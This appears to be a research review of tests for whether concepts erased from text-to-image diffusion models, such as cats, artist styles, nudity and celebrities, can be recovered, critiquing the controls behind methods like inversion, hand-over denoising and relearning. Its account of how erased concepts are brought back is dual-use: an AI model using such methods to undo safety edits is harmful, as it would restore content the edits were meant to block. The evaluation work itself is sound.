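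To check the results, they rebuilt the test for cats erased with UCE and fixed every setting before generating images of six new types of scene. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the chosen features and in none with random features. This difference of 14.6 percentage points was too small to count as a recovery by their rule. In the main results, the success rate for cats erased with UCE was 0.76.

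The two rates aren't directly comparable because the first test included only cases in which the original model drew a recognizable cat, while the new one included all 48. The original model's images passed the detector in only 21 of those 48 cases. If all seven successes fell among those 21, the rate would be a third, which is still less than half of 0.76. The effect seems to be real but considerably smaller than the main results suggest.

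Human ratings were more favorable. Three people rated 80 images for the same concept and method, 20 from each condition. An image passed if a majority recognized a cat, found the other things in the prompt, and agreed that the scene was arranged as described.

| Condition | Recognizable cat | Passed all three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Erased model | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
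| Random features added | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Chosen features added | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Half of the images with the chosen features showed a proper cat in the right scene. People recognized a cat in 90% of the original model's images, but the detector had accepted only 44% in the new scenes. Unless the two samples differ greatly, the detector misses many real cats, and the figure of 7 out of 48 may be too low. For cats, then, the main weakness is the small number of images rather than textures mistaken for animals. No one has made the same comparison for the other 66 pairs.

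There is much less evidence for newer models. In a pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, Shi and colleagues erased the English springer, a dog breed, with a closed-form method that redirected it to "cat". A classifier found the breed in 26 of 48 images from the original model and 6 from the erased one. Adding the chosen features raised the count to 11, and adding random features raised it to 8. The classifier's average confidence was 0.14 with the chosen features and 0.11 with random ones. A difference of three images could easily be chance, and here even random features seem to have weakened the erasure.

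### Why the contrasts shrink

Measurements taken before the features are added back bear on the claim that an erased model's activations still encode the target. In the tests under the consistency rule, Shi and colleagues measured how well the chosen features distinguished the two prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.75 in the original models and 0.55 in the erased ones. Some drop was inevitable because they had picked features whose contrast had weakened, but the result shows that the weakening carried over to other scenes.

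UCE should cause a loss of contrast because the U-Net no longer receives a distinct text signal for "cat". ESD-u leaves that signal unchanged, so any loss must come from the layers that process it.

Part of the shrinkage could also come from the pictures, since an erased model that draws an empty street for "cat" draws no fur for a fur feature to respond to. But for cats and UCE, the chosen features also stayed weak in the matched-input comparison, which gave both models the original model's latents. They barely responded even late in the run on "cat", when those latents contain a partly drawn cat. At least in this case, the features seem to depend more on the text than on what is already in the picture.

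Matched inputs yield largely different features, though. Shi and colleagues haven't generated images with those features, so it isn't known whether adding them back would restore cats better or worse.

When the prompt contains "cat", most of the signal in these features is missing from the erased model, which counts against the claim that the model still represents a cat internally and only hides it in the output. Later layers can still respond to the signal if someone supplies it. That ability lies in the weights, so it could survive even a perfect redirection of the word. Beerens and colleagues conclude that information about Van Gogh stays in the U-Net, which is easier to defend as a claim about weights than as one about activations.

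Some of the signal may still be present in a form that the features don't capture, since the SAEs accounted on average for only about half of the variation in the original model's activations. One experiment with an earlier version of the method also hints at a faint remaining signal. Shi and colleagues passed the UCE model's activations through an SAE and back without adding anything, and the share of images with cats rose by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the SAE.

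The SAE may have strengthened a weak cat signal by discarding everything that didn't fit its features. But because it learned those features from the original model, it could also have pushed ambiguous activations toward a cat by itself. Passing the erased model's activations on dog prompts through the same SAE would help distinguish these explanations. If cats appeared there too, the SAE would be the more likely source.

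## Whether the rest of the network can still draw the concept

Shi and colleagues restored concepts by adding features to an erased model's activations. Researchers also test for erased concepts without editing the activations, either by having the original model start a picture and the erased model finish it, or by training the erased model further and checking whether the concept comes back. If an edit that erased "cat" only redirected the text signal, the layers that used to turn that signal into a cat should still work, and the cat should return easily in both tests.

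### Finishing a picture that the original model started

Lu and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between avoiding a concept and destroying it, ran the original model on a prompt for the target for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps. An erased model then continued from that latent with the same prompt for the remaining steps. After 5 steps the latent is still mostly noise, but it already contains a rough layout. A classifier checked the finished images for the target. The table gives the detection rates from the May 2025 preprint, averaged over its ten objects and three styles.

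| Model | Target, prompt only | Target, after 5 original steps | Target, after 10 original steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
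| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

RECE repeats a closed-form edit to remove text vectors that would still produce the erased concept. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce it and then fine-tunes the model against them.

With UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD, the target almost never appeared when the erased model ran every step. When the original model ran the first tenth of the steps and the erased model ran the rest, the target appeared in about a third of the images or more. When the original model ran the first ten steps, UCE's rate was four-fifths of the original model's.

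Increasing the original steps from 5 to 10 raised the rate by 17 points for ESD-x but only 4 for ESD-u. The clearer start probably helps ESD-x more because its convolution and self-attention layers are unchanged. ESD-u seems to have lost some of its ability to finish the picture from that start.

The test doesn't fully bypass the text, because the erased model still receives the target's name. This should matter little for UCE, because Lu and colleagues used an empty prompt as its anchor, so the name should have about the same effect as no prompt. But in an ESD model that met its objective, the name would steer every step away from the target. The ESD figures may therefore understate what the network could finish with an empty prompt.

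The latent also already contains some information about the concept. A golf ball may need little more than a white disk in the right place, while an English springer needs the markings of one breed. An average over 13 concepts hides such differences. A good baseline would be the original model's score when it finishes the same latents with an empty prompt. If UCE only redirected the target's name, its 62.1% should match that baseline.

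In another test, Lu and colleagues covered the center of a picture of the target and had each model fill it in. The classifier recognized the target in 61.7% of the images completed by the gradient ascent model, compared with 77.7% for the original model. Yet they say gradient ascent produced little or no meaningful content in the gap. The classifier judged the whole picture, and the covered square was less than a fifth of it, so the classifier could often recognize the target from what was already there, even if the model hadn't drawn it.

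### Removal or damage

Lu and colleagues define avoidance as an edit that interferes with steering toward the target but leaves the model about as likely as before to draw the target when nothing steers it. In removal, steering still works, but the edit makes images of the target less likely whatever the prompt.

By this account, UCE and ESD mostly avoid the target, while gradient ascent comes closest to removing it. But gradient ascent also did the most damage to other concepts. The "unrelated concepts" in the table are the other 12 of the same 13, so the original model's 78.0% accuracy is a reasonable baseline for them. Accuracy on these concepts was 3 points below that baseline after UCE and 26 points, or a third, below it after gradient ascent.

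General damage can't explain the whole result, because gradient ascent harmed the target much more than other concepts. If it had harmed all concepts equally, the target should have appeared in about half the images, but it appeared in 3.2%, even when the original model ran the first ten steps. However, Lu and colleagues did not test whether the erased model could finish images of unrelated concepts that the original model had started. A model trained to forget golf balls might also fail to finish a church if its altered layers process another model's latents poorly.

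Gradient ascent trains on pictures of the target paired with prompts that name it, so the network could have learned to denoise badly whenever the prompt says "church" but still be able to draw churches from other inputs. Lu and colleagues found evidence against this when they tuned a new text vector on pictures of the target. The vector produced the target in 71.2% of images with UCE but only 0.6% with gradient ascent.

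Gradient ascent may also leave the steering intact. When prompted with the target's name, its images had an average CLIP similarity to the target of 24.3, compared with 22.4 for UCE, even though the classifier recognized the target less often. A model that is still steered toward the target but can only draw something similar would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, however, because the scores varied by several points within each method.

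### Steering the latent with a classifier

The version of the study published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds a test in which Lu and colleagues steer the latent directly. They train a small classifier to judge whether a noisy latent contains the target. At each denoising step, they work out which small change to the latent would make the classifier more confident that it does, and move the latent in that direction. They compare this with adding extra random noise at each step, which lets the model wander further from its usual path. Lu and colleagues also combine the two:

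| Method | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vectors | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both, the UCE and ESD-x models drew the target almost as often as the original model. The classifier has learned to recognize the target, so it supplies some information about what the target looks like. But the gradient ascent model got the same kind of help and still almost never drew the target. The classifier's information is evidently not enough unless the network also supplies much of what is needed to draw the target.

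Task vectors seemed to remove the concept in the hand-over test, where the target appeared in at most 6.1% of images, but with classifier guidance it appeared in 30.2%. STEREO resisted a five-step start and classifier guidance alone, but the target appeared in about 20% of images with a ten-step start or with noise added to the guidance. Avoidance and removal are therefore better understood as ends of a range than as two classes of methods. Of the methods tested, only gradient ascent kept the target below 5% of images in all these conditions.

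The figures for extra noise need some caution because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. Picking the best of 24 raises the success rate even if the noise does nothing. If every UCE image independently had a 4.4% chance of showing the target, 66% of sets of 24 would contain at least one success. The actual rate of 21.9% is lower, probably because the successes cluster in a few concepts. Lu and colleagues also searched over 24 strengths of classifier guidance, which may also raise the rate. However, this selection doesn't explain the large differences between methods.

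### Training on the target again

Further training is a less direct test of what the weights already contain, because it changes them. But if the network still has most of what it needs to draw the erased concept, a small change to the weights might be enough to make it draw the concept again.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried this on ESD and UCE models. One approach used DreamBooth, a standard method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, with pictures of the target as the training data. The other reversed ESD's objective, so that training pushed the noise estimate toward the target instead of away from it. A classifier then checked how often the models drew each of ten objects:

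| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed training | 76.7% | 48.8% |

In timed runs for one object, both repair approaches took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure suppresses concepts without removing the model's ability to generate them.

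The DreamBooth results give this conclusion limited support, because DreamBooth can also teach a model things it never knew. To tell relearning from new learning, one would need to know how fast DreamBooth teaches a comparable object that the original model could not draw. DreamBooth training can also make a model draw a concept less often. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5% of images, but after DreamBooth training on golf balls the rate fell to 15.0%.

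The target in the reversed training contains the difference between the noise estimates for the object's name and for an empty prompt. If the erased model supplies these estimates, the training can only amplify what that model still has, whereas if the original model supplies them, the erased model is learning from it how to draw the object. Liu and Zhang's notation suggests that the estimates come from the original model, but elsewhere they describe the training signal as coming from within the erased model.

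In a perfectly trained ESD model, the training objective makes that difference point away from the target, so adding it would not bring the target back. Since ESD models recovered the objects about as well as the original model draws them, the original probably supplied the signal. If so, the result shows that an erased model quickly relearns from a good teacher model, which is weaker evidence that it had kept the knowledge.

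Styles also came back in ESD models. The average CLIP similarity between the images and a description of the erased style fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after erasure and returned to 0.217 after reversed training. DreamBooth raised the average to 0.666. Caravaggio's score reached 0.971, compared with 0.226 in the original model. Scores this far above the original model's are more likely due to copying of the reference pictures, or a measurement problem, than to a better ability to reproduce Caravaggio's style.

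### Concepts that return without being shown

Using training data without the target would avoid much of this difficulty. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* and found that erased concepts often came back anyway.

Yuan and colleagues first tested small models that draw the ten CIFAR-10 classes from class labels instead of written prompts. They erased five classes separately, and a classifier found the erased class in none of the images. They then continued ordinary training on pictures of the other nine classes. For a method called Sfront, the erased class returned in 96% to 100% of images. For SalUn, which redirects a class to another by changing only the most relevant weights, the rate was 19% to 92%, depending on the class and on how long the erasure training lasted.

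These are the highest rates reached at any point in the later training, so they present the test somewhat favorably. The rates were lower, though often still high, when Yuan and colleagues used new pictures of the same nine classes instead of pictures from the model's original training data, ranging from 37% to nearly 100% for Sfront and from 4% to 72% for SalUn.

Next, they erased Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw 50 art styles. After erasure with ESD or with the method of Kumari and colleagues, further training on pictures in the other styles brought Van Gogh's style back in at least 91% of images. An image counted as a success if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions, which is a lenient standard. The original model also generated the training pictures, so although they were not meant to show Van Gogh's style, they might carry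 other traces of how that model works. The CIFAR-10 tests avoided this problem by using real photographs.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the erased concept's return to where erasure leaves the model's weights. The original training had brought the weights to a point where small changes no longer reduced the model's error. Erasure pushes them away from this point, but they stay nearby because the model must preserve other concepts, and the erasure objective doesn't lead them to a new stable point. Ordinary training can then bring them back.

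For example, suppose one weight affects how the network draws wheels, and both cars and trucks look best when its value is 1. An edit that erases cars lowers it to 0.6. Training on trucks moves it back toward 1, which improves cars too, even though the data contain no cars. A weight that affects only cars would stay at its edited value, because changing it would not improve trucks. On this account, a concept that returns without appearing in the training data was erased largely through weights it shares with other concepts, while much of what is specific to it survived.

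Sfront's result complicates the distinction between avoidance and removal. Like gradient ascent, Sfront raises the network's error on pictures of the target, though it also trains the network to preserve other classes. Gradient ascent looked the most like removal in the tests by Lu and colleagues, yet Sfront was the easiest method to reverse here. The models are very different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a network can fail to draw a concept from every input tried so far and still need only a small change to its weights to draw it well.

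Conversely, a concept that does not return has not necessarily been removed. Yuan and colleagues' method, DiMUM, trains the model as usual on the target's prompts paired with pictures of something else, much like the second version that Kumari and colleagues tried with Grumpy Cat. In the model with the longest DiMUM training on Van Gogh prompts, later training brought his style back in at most 1% of images. At least 91% of the images showed the substitute style, Abstractionism, at every point the researchers checked.

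DiMUM redirects the prompt and has no loss term meant to reduce the network's ability to draw the target. The target still doesn't return after further training, which suggests that a redirection can be stable. The lack of recovery is therefore weak evidence of whether the network could still draw Van Gogh from another input.

### Attention heads that stay the same

People often fine-tune public models on subjects unrelated to the erased concept, such as their own pets or products. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took models from which guns had been erased and fine-tuned them to draw a particular dog, using four reference pictures. On their basic measure of how often the erasure fails, ESD's rate rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth and to 6% or 10% after two other kinds of fine-tuning. UCE's rose from 8% to between 10% and 14%. These increases are far smaller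 than those in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. With one set of adversarial prompts, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24% after DreamBooth.

Li and colleagues examined attention heads to find out what fine-tuning leaves unchanged. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own part of the query, key and value matrices. Each head computes its own attention map and output, and the layer combines the outputs.

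They began with the original model and fine-tuned it on concepts unrelated to the target with DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, while Custom Diffusion changes only a limited part of the network. At several points in each run, they recorded every head's output for the same prompts, starting noise and denoising steps. They then found the r directions in which each head's outputs varied most, and compared them with the directions before fine-tuning:

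similarity = ‖U_startᵀ U_later‖² / r

Here the columns of each U are the r directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The similarity is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other. For a single direction that turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.64.

A head could keep its directions while its output shrinks to almost nothing, so Li and colleagues also measured the average length m of the output vectors:

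change in size = |log(m_later / m_start)|

Halving and doubling the length both give 0.69. A head's stability score increases with similarity across all the fine-tuning runs and decreases with changes in size and fluctuations in either measure.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models that had already undergone erasure, and measured how far each head's output was from its output in the original model. For all the erasure methods compared, the 30 most stable heads were closer to the original than 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. They infer that the stable heads keep structures from the original model, which later training can use again. This fits the idea that erasure leaves the parts that draw a concept largely intact, since the concept could then return quickly.

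But the heads may be close to the original model's because of how they were chosen. A head that changes little when the original model is fine-tuned will probably also change little when an erased model is. If erasure had left such a head close to the original, it would stay close whether or not it had anything to do with guns. To show that heads move back toward the original, one would have to compare their distances from it just before and just after the later fine-tuning. Linking the heads to guns would also require comparing prompts about guns with prompts about other things.

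The distances also depend on the size of a head's output because they are absolute, while the stability score measures only relative changes in size. A head with outputs of length 1 moves a distance of 0.5 when they change by half, but a head with outputs of length 10 moves a distance of 1 when they change by only a tenth. If the stable heads have small outputs, they could look closer to the original without being better preserved. Dividing each distance by the length of the original output would rule this out.

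Li and colleagues used the stable heads to design an erasure method, SHACE, that keeps those heads' weights fixed and makes its changes elsewhere. They reason that later training tends to preserve the stable heads' original behavior and might therefore undo any erasure stored there. Their comparison of different choices of heads tests this more directly than the distances do. It gives failure rates for "gun" before and after DreamBooth training on the dog:

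| Heads kept fixed during erasure | Basic measure, before and after | One set of adversarial prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 30 random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

Keeping any 30 heads fixed prevented most of the return on the basic measure, and the stable heads did no better than the others. With the adversarial prompts, the model that kept the stable heads fixed had a much lower failure rate, but most of that advantage predated the dog training. During that training, the failure rate rose by 6 points with the stable heads fixed, 8 with random ones and 10 with the least stable. The choice of heads therefore seems to affect how well the erasure works initially more than how long it lasts.

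SHACE also leaves the stable heads' original weights unchanged. Whatever those heads contribute to drawing a gun, training on a dog brings the erased gun back less often than when erasure can change every head. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on the erased concept itself could still bring it back.

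## Telling what the model kept from what the test supplied

When an erased model generates its target again, the information in the image came partly from the model's weights and partly from the test. A half-denoised latent, features from the original model and a batch of training images each give the network information about the target that an ordinary prompt doesn't. If a network that had never learned the target could also generate it from that information, the recovery isn't evidence that erasure left any of the concept behind.

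The pictures used to train a model during a test can teach it a great deal. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out pictures that contained paintings, drawings or other art. The model's text encoder had learned from text alone. For each of 17 artists, the study then trained small additions to the weights on 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings. When the resulting models restyled existing pictures, people judged the results about as close to the artists' work as those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of additions. The paper estimates that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had trained on more than 191 million pictures containing art.

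About 7 in 1,000 of the pictures that passed the filter still showed something like a sculpture or a logo. Even so, a few dozen paintings were evidently enough to teach a style to a model that had seen almost no art. So when DreamBooth training brings a painter's style back to an erased model, as in the tests by Liu and Zhang, the model may have learned the style again from the reference pictures.

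Another technique, StyleAligned, did give different results with the two models. It imposes the style of a reference picture during generation, without training. Its outputs scored 0.47 for similarity to the artist's work with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph-only model. Earlier exposure to art made a large difference here, so a test of this kind can give some evidence of what a model already has.

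### Redrawing a picture from noise

Some tests, like the one in *M-ErasureBench*, work backward from a picture of the erased concept to a starting noise from which a model can redraw that picture. This technique, called inversion, relies on samplers that add no randomness after the first step, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) applied inversion to nine erasure methods and six targets. A classifier recognized a church in 96% of the redrawn church pictures for each of the seven erased models tested, and for the original model. For Van Gogh's style, the rate was 88% for each of six erased models and the original. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased information persists. But erasure changed neither rate, so the test may only measure how well these models redraw pictures in general.

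One check by Rusanovsky and colleagues suggests that the test itself can supply part of the picture. They cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, and used inversion to have a model with "church" erased redraw the result. When they put the redrawn patches back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than the original picture's, although a classifier's score for "church" had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The model had presumably never learned to draw scrambled pictures, yet it partly redrew this one. Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for this purpose, but reply that the scrambled picture needed a less plausible starting noise and came out worse than an ordinary picture.

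Inversion can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose a network always estimates zero noise. The sampler then subtracts nothing, and each step only multiplies the latent by a fixed factor. If the steps together multiply it by ten, inversion divides the picture's latent by ten, and generation multiplies it by ten again. The picture comes back perfectly because the "noise" that inversion found was a faint copy of it. In a real model, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished latent, so it can encode the whole picture.

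In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used inversion with an empty prompt, because erasure interferes with prompts that name the target. Their test recovered Van Gogh's style in 44% to 80% of cases, depending on the erasure method. They wrote that this result "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts". They had not yet reported results of the same test on a network that contained no concepts.

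### An untrained network as a control

In August 2026, the same group (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues) supplied that control in *TINA+*. They ran several versions of the test on a U-Net with random weights, using 50 pictures for each of two targets. Any recognizable target in the output was a false positive.

| Version of the test | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion with an empty prompt | 48% | 86% |
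| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, starting from a slightly noisy picture | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA found Van Gogh's style in 44% of cases for the model erased with STEREO, a lower rate than for a network that had learned nothing. TINA's success rates alone therefore couldn't show that an erased model had kept the style.

TINA+ adds a penalty for paths from picture to noise on which the sum of the latent's squared numbers falls far below its expected value in real diffusion. As random noise builds up, this sum should rise from the picture's own value toward about 16,384, because each number in standard random noise has an average square of 1. On the untrained network, the sum collapsed instead. The same happens on the toy network, where dividing every number by ten divides the sum by a hundred. TINA+ also starts from the picture with some ordinary noise mixed in, but this alone removed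 only some of the false positives.

The untrained network's pictures of Taylor Swift looked less like their targets with TINA+ than with TINA, in addition to falling below a classifier's threshold. Their distance from the targets on DreamSim, a measure of visual difference trained to match human judgments, rose from 0.14 to 0.63. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and the control covered only one style and one face.

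### What the control leaves open

Xiang and colleagues still recovered most erased targets under the new requirement. They tested twelve erasure methods, but not every method on every target.

| Erased target | Models tested | Average recovery | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8 | 91.7% | 73.7%, 100% |
| Van Gogh's style | 8 | 66.8% | 46%, 74% |
| Church, garbage truck, parachute, tench | 8 for each object | 83.1% | 64%, 94% |
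| Three celebrities | 2 for each person | 82.0% | 46%, 98% |

They also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a transformer model without a U-Net. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

These results are better evidence than the earlier ones because the version of the test that produced them fails on an untrained network. But an untrained network can't draw anything, while an erased model can still draw almost everything except its target. The control therefore doesn't show whether a network that had learned about walls, towers and skies, but never about churches, could redraw a church from suitable noise.

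The requirement added in TINA+ is unlikely to settle whether the model kept the target or the test supplied it. On the original Stable Diffusion, the penalty stayed inactive because the paths already behaved like diffusion. An erased model has also learned from ordinary pictures, so its paths would probably pass whether or not it had kept the target. The recovery rates for Van Gogh's style are consistent with this, since they changed little between TINA and TINA+. They went from 70% to 60% for ESD and from 44% to 46% for STEREO, and stayed at 72% for MACE.

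People use inversion to edit their own photographs of rooms, pets and faces that weren't in the model's training data. As a control, a researcher could therefore test how faithfully the erased model redraws a newly invented object or the face of someone absent from that data. If it redrew either as faithfully as the erased target, its ability to redraw the target wouldn't be evidence that it had kept the target.

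### Clusters at the bottleneck

For each of the four objects, Xiang and colleagues also fed 50 recovered noises, with an empty prompt, to the ESD model for that object and averaged the bottleneck activations over image positions. They then plotted the noises and the activations with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional data on a flat map so that close neighbors stay close. The noises showed little grouping by object, but the activations formed four distinct clusters. *TINA* presents this pattern as confirmation that knowledge of the targets persists, while *TINA+* describes it only as consistent with that conclusion.

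The noises could have contained the differences even if the map didn't show them. Suppose the same 1,000 numbers are 0.1 higher in the noises for churches, and each number has a standard deviation of 1. Two random noises are about 181 apart, and the shift changes that distance by far less than 1%. But the average of those 1,000 numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so a shift of 0.1 is easy to detect. A layer that happened to average them would separate churches from the other objects, even if the network had never learned what a church is.

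The four objects came from four different erased models, which could also explain the clusters. Each edit changed the weights differently, and this could separate the activations even if all four models received identical noises. Feeding the same set of random noises to all four would show how much of the separation comes from the differences in weights.

The plot can't distinguish knowledge stored in the network from information in the noise. A fairer test would run all 200 recovered noises through a single network with an empty prompt, so that only the noise could make the activations differ. Stored knowledge might still help to sort the information in the noise. Repeating the test with the original model, an untrained network and one trained without these objects would show how much it helps.

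### Models that never learned the concept

The most useful reference is a model trained from scratch without the target, since it has had the chance to learn everything else. Under a given test, it shows what the supplied information and general knowledge of pictures can achieve together. If all three models take the same test, one can estimate how much of the original's advantage the erased model has kept:

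share kept = (erased − reference) / (original − reference)

For example, if a cat appears in 80% of the original model's pictures, 60% of the erased model's and 40% of the reference model's, the share is one half. If a cat also appeared in 80% of the reference model's pictures, we could learn nothing from the test about what erasure had left.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) calls retraining without the data exact unlearning, the ideal that methods using less compute are meant to approximate. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) takes the images of a retrained model as the ground truth for erasure, but the researchers lacked the resources to train one. No published study seems to have compared an erased text-to-image diffusion model with one retrained without the concept.

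*Designing to Forget* (2026) tests smaller generators that have unlearned a CIFAR-10 class, scoring them by how closely their pictures match those of a retrained model. This shows whether the two models behave alike in normal use, but they could still respond differently to other inputs or further training.

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) compared how readily unlearned and retrained models learn the missing class. The models were variational autoencoders, simpler generators that turn a random code directly into a picture. Each model trained for 50 steps on 20 pictures of the missing class. Each unlearned model's score was the increase in how often it drew that class, divided by the retrained model's increase. A score of 1 means the two learned the class equally well.

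The four models that had unlearned male faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, scored 1.33 to 1.53. They gained more from the same pictures than the retrained model did, which suggests that they had kept something useful. On handwritten digits, with the digit 1 unlearned, the scores were only 0 to 0.32.

Mandal and Gottwald take the low scores for digits as a sign that unlearning succeeded. But a model that had simply lost the digit should learn it about as fast as one that never had it. Slower learning suggests that unlearning left some obstacle or damage behind. The model that scored 0 had undergone gradient ascent, which ruined its pictures in general and raised their distance from real digits from 20.7 to 612.3. Each score comes from a single run, with 128 generated pictures per measurement. Mandal and Gottwald didn't repeat the comparison for their diffusion transformer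 because training a reference would have taken too much compute.

For painters' styles, the photograph-only model trained by Ren and colleagues could serve as a rough reference for Stable Diffusion. They report that it took 11,432 GPU-hours to train, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two models also differ in their training photographs and text encoders, so any gap between their results would need careful interpretation. Nobody seems to have tested whether the photograph-only model can redraw Van Gogh's pictures from noise. If it did so about as often as the erased models do, the TINA+ results for his style would no longer suggest that those models had kept it.

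### Which controls each test has had

An untrained network and a retrained one are controls on the model, but tests also need controls on the inputs they supply. A random input of the same size shows whether any disturbance would produce the same effect, and an input for a different concept shows whether the effect is specific to the target. Comparisons between models also need matched inputs.

| Test | What it supplies | Controls so far | Main gaps |
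|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing a picture from noise | Up to 16,384 numbers for each picture | Original model; untrained network for two targets | Retrained model; pictures of things no model has seen |
| Finishing a started picture | A partly denoised latent and the target's name | Original model; several erasure methods on the same test | Retrained model; latents started for unrelated concepts |
| Tuning a text vector | 768 numbers, tuned on pictures of the target | Several erasure methods on the same test | Untrained and retrained models |
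| Adding features | A fixed direction at each of three blocks | Random and wrong-concept features; matched inputs in one case | Retrained model |
| Further training | Pictures of the target or of other things | Retrained model for small generators; photograph-only model for styles | Retrained text-to-image model |
| Linear probe | Labels for the prompts | No published test on an erased U-Net | Control labels, matched inputs and reference models |

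SAE-Audit has the best controls on the supplied input, but they can't show whether the erased model builds the target from that input. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it might. Jang and colleagues' test of a classifier that had never trained on birds shows why this question needs a reference model.

The amount of information a test supplies also matters. SAE-Audit adds at most 3,840 numbers, the same ones for every picture, so it can't specify a different cat for each scene. An inverted noise, by contrast, can specify every detail of one picture. If the same added numbers lead to many different and complete cats, the network must be supplying the variety, and probably much of the cat's structure. Counting numbers measures the supplied information only roughly, because one number can be precise or nearly irrelevant.

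Selecting among outputs also supplies information, though usually very little. In their test with extra noise, Lu and colleagues kept the best of 24 pictures, which supplies less than 5 bits, too few to describe what a golf ball or an English springer looks like. The targets that appeared in that test are therefore better evidence of stored knowledge than a higher rate from inversion, even though the selection inflates the test's rates.

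### When a test finds nothing

A test may fail because the concept is gone or because the test couldn't reach it. Lu and colleagues found the target in 58.2% of images from the RECE model when they used a tuned text vector, but in only 7.2% when they used adversarial prompts. For the gradient ascent model, the tuned vector produced the target in 0.6% of images and adversarial prompts in 6.5%. They also show cases where tuned inputs failed on gradient ascent and STEREO models, but adding random noise with the same prompt and seed brought the target back.

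The contrast is sharper for celebrities erased with STEREO. Five kinds of prompt search recovered none of the three people, while TINA+ recovered them in 46% to 94% of cases. Neither result shows whether the faces remain in the model, because the prompt searches could only reach them through text and TINA+ started from pictures of them.

A null result also depends on the strength and form of the input. Shi and colleagues limit their null result to the direction and strength they tested, and the Monet and Van Gogh styles that failed to return with 30 features often returned with the whole contrast. Before concluding anything from a failure, researchers should check that the test can succeed on a model known to have kept the concept, such as an original U-Net behind a filter that replaces "cat" with "dog". If the test can't find cats in that model, failing to find them in an erased model is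 weak evidence that the concept is gone.

A model can also fail to recover a concept because it is damaged, even if the concept was not removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds that some language models regained little of the unlearned material after further training because their general behavior had already collapsed. Two models whose general behavior had changed less regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. If an image generator fails to recover cats, researchers should therefore run the same test on dogs or trucks to check that the generator can still respond to the kind of help the test provides.

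The same few examples can restore what a model forgot or fail to, depending on how a researcher uses them. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) warns that the failure of ordinary relearning on image classifiers "does not imply safety". Its own method restored accuracy on the forgotten data by using clusters that remained in the classifiers' internal features.

A null result may also stop holding once the model is edited again. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) reports that training images a diffusion model had apparently forgotten became recoverable after later updates meant to remove other images. The study covers individual images rather than concepts, but the same problem could arise when a developer erases one concept after another, so the developer needs to repeat the tests for earlier concepts after each edit.
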